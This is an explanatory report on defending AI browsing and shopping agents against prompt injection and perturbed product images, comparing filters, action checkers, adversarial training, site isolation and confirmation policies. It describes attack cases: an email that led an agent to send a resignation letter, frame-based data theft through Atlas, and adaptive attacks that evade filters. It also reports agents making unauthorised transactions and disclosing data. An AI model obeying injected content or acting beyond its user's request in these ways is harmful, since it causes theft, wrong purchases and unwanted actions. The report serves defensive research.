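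A misleading caption can reveal an attack if another model describes the same picture correctly. Wu and colleagues used this comparison to protect the GPT-4o agent that relied on a separate captioner. They had GPT-4o describe each picture independently and replaced the captioner's text whenever the two descriptions disagreed. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to nearly zero.

Simpler defences did much worse. Telling GPT-4o to trust the picture over the text and ignore malicious instructions did not help, even when the researchers told it to stop as soon as it noticed a conflict. Having GPT-4o paraphrase all the untrusted text reduced the attack's success rate only to 27.5%.

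The consistency check requires an extra model call for every picture, and 70% of the pages in the study had more than ten pictures. An attacker can also target the model that does the checking. In an earlier test by Wu and colleagues, 38% of GPT-4o's own captions served the attacker, so they put the upper limit on success at 38% for an attacker determined to defeat the check. They did not measure the actual rate.

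Some perturbations may leave two models' descriptions in agreement. If a photo makes both models mistake a cheap watch for a Rolex, their descriptions will match and both will be wrong. The models might also accurately describe a perturbed photo of a rug, even though the perturbation makes the agent give the rug too much weight.

A filter can also inspect the caption for instructions. Liu and colleagues collected 298 captions that a captioner produced from perturbed photos. Only 94 of them contained an explicit instruction. Together, their text detectors caught 40% of those 94 and 8% of the other 204, with no false alarms on harmless captions. The captions they missed could still mislead an agent, for instance by giving the wrong colour for a product.

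### Checking the proposed action

A filter on actions can stop an attack without detecting the attack itself, if it can detect that the agent's next step is dangerous or unrelated to the user's request.

In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk, according to how serious and reversible the consequences would be. Following a link is safe, adding an item to a basket is low-risk, and deleting an account is high-risk. Training a small model on these labels raised the share of high-risk actions it recognised from 20% to 76%. Zheng and colleagues consider this too low for high-stakes use.

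Even a perfect version of this filter would let an agent open the page for the wrong rug, because following a product link is safe whichever rug it leads to. The filter might flag the order, but it would also flag an order for the right rug.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes DeAction, which compares each action an agent proposes with the user's request. A quick check approves obvious steps, such as opening an email program when the user wants to send an email. For less clear steps, a language model checks the screen for injected instructions, works out what the action would do, predicts its consequences and judges whether it serves the request. If the action fails this test, DeAction sends the agent an explanation so the agent can propose another.

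The researchers tested DeAction on three agents in an environment with written injections, and on ordinary computer tasks without attacks:

| Agent | Attack success without / with DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed without / with DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% / 6% | 42.9% / 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% / 4% | 26.0% / 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% / 2% | 39.0% / 39.6% |

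This is a large reduction with little loss of ordinary performance. However, DeAction slows the agent, taking up 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds of an average step.

DeAction would have a clear signal if a perturbed image made a shopping agent open a terminal. The signal would be much weaker if the user asked for a wool rug under $200 and the image made the agent choose another $180 wool rug, because that choice still fits the request. Cases like Qian and Kang's test fall in between. Their user asked for the cheapest item and the agent chose an expensive one, a mistake that a careful price comparison could expose. Ning and colleagues did not test perturbed images, so how often DeAction would detect the resulting actions is unknown.

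The image might also mislead the checking model, as in Wu and colleagues' tests of self-checking agents. This is less likely if the checker and the agent use unrelated models, but even a checker that sees both rugs accurately may find nothing wrong with the attacker's rug.

### Three defences against WebMirage

Han and colleagues tested one defence at each of the three points against their perturbed product photos. For the page, they used the detector from *WebSentinel* (2026), which extracts suspicious passages and checks whether each fits the rest of the page. The other two were the caption consistency check and WebGuard:

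| Defence | What triggers it | Harmless tasks done correctly | Clicks on the attacker's item |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 91.9% |
| WebSentinel | Suspicious text on the page | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Consistency check | Conflicting descriptions of a picture | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| WebGuard | A risky action | 100% | 91.9% |

The consistency check prevented very few attacks and caused the agent to fail 7.5% of harmless tasks. WebGuard changed neither the attack success rate nor the failure rate on harmless tasks. Han and colleagues point out that their images can change which item the agent selects without adding text, altering a caption or causing a risky action. Other researchers had built these defences for different purposes, so the result is evidence of a gap in coverage, not of failure at those purposes.

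Han and colleagues then tried a defence designed for WebMirage. The attack makes the model write the label of the attacker's item, so they gave every item a new random six-character label at each step. On 630 retail tasks, attack success fell from 93.8% to 11.7%. However, the agents completed only 15.9% of harmless tasks, so the attack failed largely because the agents no longer worked. Training models to use random labels might restore their performance, but it is not known whether the defence would still protect them.

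### When the attacker knows the filter

Like purifiers, filters can fail once attackers learn how they work. Zhang and colleagues measured this in November 2026 with AdaptiveVPI, a set of 360 test pages based on ten websites. Each page had a pop-up that made an ordinary-looking request, such as signing in again after a session had expired. The dangerous destination was in the page's code but not visible on the screen.

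The attackers knew how each defence worked but did not have its weights, and could test pages on the defended agent beforehand. An attack counted as successful only if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a fake sign-in page or granted a permission before any alarm was raised. The average success rate was 91.99% across 11 defence configurations for agents that received both the screenshot and a list of page elements, and 91.87% across 10 for agents that received only the screenshot.

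The table compares these attackers with ones who used the same fixed pages against every defence:

| Defence | Screenshot and elements: fixed pages | Screenshot and elements: attacker knows the defence | Screenshot only: fixed pages | Screenshot only: attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
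| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

WARD gave almost no protection even against the fixed pages, although it had caught every attack in four other collections. The pop-ups resembled ordinary website notices, which WARD had learned not to flag. SnapGuard did much better on the fixed pages, but nearly all its alarms came from the smoothness measurement, which plain borders in some screenshots had helped to trigger. Its protection depended heavily on how the pages happened to look, and most of it disappeared when the attackers knew about the measurement.

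The 92% is evidence about filters in general, and against relying on a high score from a fixed test, but it does not measure how often perturbed images succeed, because Zhang and colleagues excluded pixel perturbations. The result for DeAction may be too pessimistic, because the researchers ran it on an open model with eight billion parameters, while Ning and colleagues used GPT-5.1.

After Zhang and colleagues retrained the WARD filter on pages containing their new attacks, it stopped every fixed attack but also flagged many harmless pages. When they replaced the malicious pop-ups with legitimate notices, the retrained filter flagged 39% of the pages for screenshot-only agents and 77% for the other agents. The original filter had flagged about 1%.

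### How many alarms would be real?

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose agents visit a million pages, 100 of which contain an attack. A filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages:

true alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

share of alarms that are real = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

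Only about one alarm in 112 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless page in 11,000. At its measured false-alarm rate of 0.25%, WARD would raise about 2,500 false alarms on the same million pages. Even if it caught all 100 attacks, about 96% of its alarms would be false.

Checking many items on each page makes this worse. If a filter checks *n* items and wrongly flags each with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless page is

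1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Liu and colleagues applied this formula to pages with an average of 6.7 comments. Their combined text detectors wrongly flagged 2.5% of comments, which implies false alarms on 15.5% of pages. SnapGuard's 4% rate for single photos would mean a false alarm on about 56% of pages with 20 photos. Checking each photo separately would help to find a small perturbation, but it would also cause false alarms on many pages.

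Requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but it can remove nearly all the protection. In *WAInjectBench*, flagging an image when any one detector raised an alarm caught 49.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13.8% of harmless images. When Liu and colleagues required a majority of detectors to agree, the false alarms disappeared, but the detectors caught only 1.2% of attacks.

A false alarm does more harm if it ends the task or interrupts the user than if it makes the agent reconsider, which may take only a few seconds. In the tests by Ning and colleagues, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agent then found an acceptable action in 78% of those cases. This helps explain why DeAction barely changed performance on ordinary tasks despite intervening so often. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, an alarm ended the run. With the smaller model they used, DeAction raised an alarm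 in 43 of 60 harmless runs for agents that received page elements.

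## What protects the user when an image gets past the filters?

Limits on what an agent can access can stop many commands from a hijacked agent, but they rarely stop a wrong purchase that looks ordinary. To catch such a purchase, users depend on the model reading the altered photo correctly or on checking the order themselves.

Suppose two shoppers' agents each view a perturbed photo. One opens an attacker's website and types its user's home address into a form. The other buys a $180 wool rug from a dishonest seller when a better one was available for the same price. The first agent has plainly left its task, but the second seems to have completed it, so a defence can work well for one shopper and do nothing for the other.

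### Training the model on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they train it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. For images, the aim is to

minimise E[max *L*(*f*(*x* + *v*), *y*)], with |*v*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every value *i*

*x* is a picture, *y* is the right answer, *f* is the model and *L* is its error. The "max" means searching for the change *v* that misleads the model most within the perturbation budget *ε*. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on that worst case. Training takes much more computation with this search. If the search takes ten steps, each picture needs about eleven rounds of calculation instead of one.

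Developers can also limit this training to the image encoder, the component that turns a picture into the numbers that the rest of the model reads. They train a new encoder *g* so that its output for an altered picture stays close to the old encoder's output *g*₀ for the original:

minimise E[max ‖*g*(*x* + *v*) − *g*₀(*x*)‖²]

The result is called a robust image encoder. Its output resembles the old encoder's, so developers can swap it in without retraining the language part of the model.

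In principle, this approach could help both shoppers, because it weakens the perturbation before the model makes a decision. But an encoder that ignores every change of up to 16 steps must also ignore equally faint real details, such as the weave of a pale rug. Training with a smaller budget preserves more detail but leaves the model vulnerable to larger changes. Attacks on shopping agents have used budgets from 8/255 to 64/255.

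Ordinary fine-tuning is no substitute for adversarial training. Three of the four fine-tuned models that Seip and Hein tested were as vulnerable as the originals. Han and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained model against WebMirage, so their results don't show how much adversarial training would help a shopping agent or how much accuracy the agent would lose.

OpenAI uses adversarial training for its browsing agent, but the training it describes is against written instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to act as the attacker. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the browsing agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker revises the injection several times before finalizing it. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks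 that succeed.

In one attack found this way, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI gave all Atlas users a newly trained model in December 2025, but said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

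This training teaches a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. There is little reason to expect it to protect against a perturbed rug photo, because the photo contains no instruction to ignore.

### Why did random labels break both the attack and the agent?

WebMirage makes the model write a particular label. In the agent code that Han and colleagues reproduce, labels are one or two capital letters, so there are at most 26 + 26² = 702 of them. The researchers could therefore prepare each image on many versions of a page and cover the labels that its item was likely to receive.

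The defence labels items with random six-character codes, such as "D7F3C9". Each character can take 16 values, so there are 16⁶, or about 16.8 million, possible codes, too many for an attacker to prepare for them all. The software gives the model a list of items with these codes and uses the same codes to look up the model's choice, so a model that copies the right code still clicks on the right item.

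But the models could seldom do this. They had to connect an unfamiliar code to a product and then reproduce it without a mistake. For example, a model that got each character right 74% of the time, independently of the others, would get a six-character code right only about 16% of the time.

These are the results for SeeAct on 630 retail tasks, all of which the agents had completed with ordinary labels:

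| Model | Attack success, ordinary labels | Attack success, random labels | Harmless tasks done correctly, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 92.5% | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 90.0% | 13.4% | 16.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | 93.8% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | 94.3% | 17.7% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 98.2% | 10.2% | 17.5% |
| Average | 93.8% | 11.7% | 15.9% |

Phi-3 Vision coped best with the codes and was misled most often by the attack, while MiniCPM-o coped worst and was misled least. On average, the attacker succeeded about three quarters as often as an unattacked agent completed its task (11.7/15.9 ≈ 0.74). This ratio is only a rough guide because it compares separate runs, but it suggests that attack success fell mostly because agents could no longer click on what they meant to.

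Training models to use the codes might not preserve the protection. If a perturbed photo makes one rug look like the best choice, a model that has learned to copy codes could copy that rug's code. Random labels also can't stop a command that contains no label, such as one that opens a fixed web address.

### How far can a misled agent reach?

Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script from one origin (a combination of protocol, domain and port) normally cannot read or change content from another. If a user has a bank's page and an attacker's page open together, the attacker's page can't read the bank balance.

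An agent can weaken the barrier that the same-origin policy puts between two sites, because it acts for the user, who is allowed to visit both. *Mind the Web* (2025) points out that the policy restricts scripts but does not apply to an agent's authorised actions across sites. An agent that runs as a browser extension also inherits the user's logged-in accounts. Agents carry information between sites, too. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes how these browsers keep a history of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses, which the agent uses in later steps.

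In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how much access the agents in seven browsers had. They built test websites and ran the experiments by hand in January and February 2026. Some of the pages contained a frame, a smaller page from another address embedded in the main one. Many advertisements appear in frames.

| Agent | Read a frame from another site | Typed into a page at the user's request | Read a password hidden behind dots |
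|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only after switching to Agent Mode | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

An agent that can read one site's content and type into another site's page can carry data from the first to the second. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed this with Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page contained a frame from a second site, along with instructions to include the frame's content in any summary and then enter the summary in a form that submitted automatically. When the user asked for a summary, the agent sent the second site's content to the attacker.

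The attack also worked in the other direction, with the frame stealing data from the page around it. This version is more worrying in practice because ordinary pages routinely display frames from advertisers, while sites with private data often block other pages from embedding them.

Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet had the access needed for the same attack, but they refused the researchers' simple injections. The researchers didn't try to develop more sophisticated ones. They argue that the barrier between sites is now only as strong as each agent's resistance to injection. Claude for Chrome could also run new code inside a page, which would give a successful attacker more power.

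The study used written instructions, so it shows what a misled agent could reach, not how often a perturbed image would mislead one. An image would first have to make the agent issue the right series of commands, which is much harder than making it prefer a product. But images in advertisements seem to reach some of these agents as pixels. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome missed text scrolled out of view inside another site's frame, so the researchers concluded that both were reading such frames from screenshots.

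Stored conversations may prolong an attack's effects. Near the end of the experiments, Comet correctly listed the animals that a fictional person, Alice, said she liked on pages it had visited earlier. A false statement on a malicious page could have entered the same list without any injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that an agent might later repeat a fake bank's phone number in this way. A false product description that an agent formed from a perturbed photo could in principle persist too, but they did not test images.

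### Separating the plan from the page

One way to restrict an agent is to have it plan before it reads any untrusted content. A planning component sees only the user's request and decides which steps the task needs. Another component reads the web pages and returns information, such as a product's name and price, but cannot add steps. Roesner and Kohlbrenner include this kind of isolation among several recent attempts to build security into the system around the model.

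The design should stop the agent from sending a home address to an attacker, because the plan never included visiting an unknown site. It would not stop an image from making the agent choose the wrong rug, because the plan has to include a step such as "choose the best wool rug under $200", and the component that carries out this step has to look at the photos. The separation protects the user less when a task leaves more decisions to that component.

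### Restricting sites and data

A browser can also limit which sites an agent may use during a task. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, Google Chrome's "Agent Origin Sets" restrict the agent to origins related to the task. They note that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are related, or whether a malicious page could influence that decision. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

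Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. The security firm demonstrated data theft and confusion between logged-in sessions on real products. It did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure.

If the attacker's website is outside the permitted set, a hijacked command to open it fails. The restriction is weaker when the attacker can receive data on a permitted site, for instance if the agent posts private details in a public product review. Limiting the data the agent can see would help there, since an agent that doesn't have the user's address cannot publish it.

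None of this helps the shopper with the wrong rug, because the photo, the product and the payment page are all on the shop's own site, which the agent needs to do its job.

The tightest restrictions also remove much of an agent's usefulness. When a user clicks a button to summarise a page, Firefox AI Mode sends the agent the text of the main page and leaves out any frames. The agent can't type or click. A researcher quoted by the University of Washington calls how to make these browsers safe "still an open question".

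### Browsing without logging in

Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent starts without access to the user's accounts. In this mode, a compromised agent can't read the user's email, send messages from their account or use a saved payment card. It can still open a malicious website or leak anything the user typed into the request.

Logged-out browsing also prevents many purchases. In the WebMirage tests, some wrong picks were never completed as orders because the agent reached a login page, which would have stopped a correct order too. If the user then logs in and pays for whatever is in the basket, the attacker still makes the sale.

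In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI recommends logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. That is sensible advice against data theft, but a seller's perturbed photo would be most useful when the agent is shopping on a trusted marketplace, and a narrow request doesn't prevent the agent from picking the wrong item.

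### Asking the user first

OpenAI says that its agent pauses for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase. How well this protects the user depends partly on what triggers the pause. If ordinary software blocks every payment until the user clicks a button, a misled model can't bypass this step. But if the model itself decides when to pause, an attack that controls its commands might make it continue without asking for approval.

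OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a policy that works through the model. Written instructions tell it when to seek approval, and OpenAI trains it to follow them. The company measured the effect in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates are higher than in ordinary use:

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without / with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without / with policy |
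|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% / 8.0% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% / 7.4% | 6.8% / 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% / 8.4% | 1.7% / 1.4% |
| Private data disclosed | 14.1% / 8.8% | 4.3% / 4.5% |

The confirmation policy prevented most of the older model's unauthorised transactions. It made less difference to Astra, which made fewer mistakes without it. The tests did not involve injections, so although they show that confirmation catches an agent's own errors, they don't measure how well it works against an attacker.

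An approval request also works only if the user reads it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that people don't reliably notice or act on security warnings, and that frequent requests lead them to approve without thinking. They found that approval requests often stopped their own simple injections, but they advise against relying on users' attention.

A user who reads the confirmation request will probably notice an unexpected message to a stranger or a payment to an unknown site. A wrong purchase is harder to spot, and how hard depends on the trick. The perturbation misleads only the model, so a cheap watch that the agent takes for a Rolex still looks like a cheap watch to the user in the confirmation window. A user who asked for the cheapest item may notice a high price. But someone who asked for a wool rug under $200 and sees one for $180 has no reason to object, unless the request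 shows the alternatives the agent rejected.

### What do the companies test?

OpenAI reports large improvements against written injections. In its internal tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra. The security company Gray Swan also tested the model on 1,810 selected attacks involving coding, software tools and computer use. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for repeated attempts matters more for content that stays on a page, because many agents may load it.

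OpenAI ran further tests on its Dots, always-on agents that each have a cloud computer and a browser. In each of 100 runs, a Dot received 500 emails, 166 of which contained attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. Emails within a run are not independent tests, so it is safer to count runs, and 100 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per run. Human testers found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for approval. OpenAI says changes to the confirmation policy fixed these problems in the scenarios it retested.

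The injection tests in the GPT-6 Astra card use malicious instructions, and its image tests use forbidden requests that combine words and pictures. The card doesn't mention perturbed images in either set of tests, and neither does OpenAI's account of how it hardened Atlas. The results are also for a model that OpenAI has since updated, and it published a separate *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

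Anthropic reports that in its agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor in resisting prompt injection, including in browsers. According to The Decoder, attacks on the browsing agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Astra's rate is 8.5%, but the two companies may have used different sets of attacks, so the figures don't show which model is safer.

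Progress has been fast. VentureBeat reported that an attacker who made 200 attempts against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, broke through in 57.1% of cases when the model was operating a screen, even with Anthropic's safeguards on. Anthropic published that result in February 2026.

Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an adaptive attacker that combined many injection techniques already known to work, which is a tougher test than a fixed list of attacks. But the example attack in The Decoder's account is hidden text on a web page, and even a perfect score against written injections would be little evidence that the extension can resist a photo with no written instruction.

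Roesner and Kohlbrenner summarise Google's public description of the design of Chrome's agent, but they quote no attack success rates from it. Their comparison therefore can't be used to judge how well Origin Sets work against written injections or perturbed images.

Outside demonstrations give some reason for caution about the companies' scores. Heath Callahan reported for Forkast that in August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs presented an attack on Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The user only had to visit a compromised page. The attack used hidden instructions, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both been working to make their agents resist.
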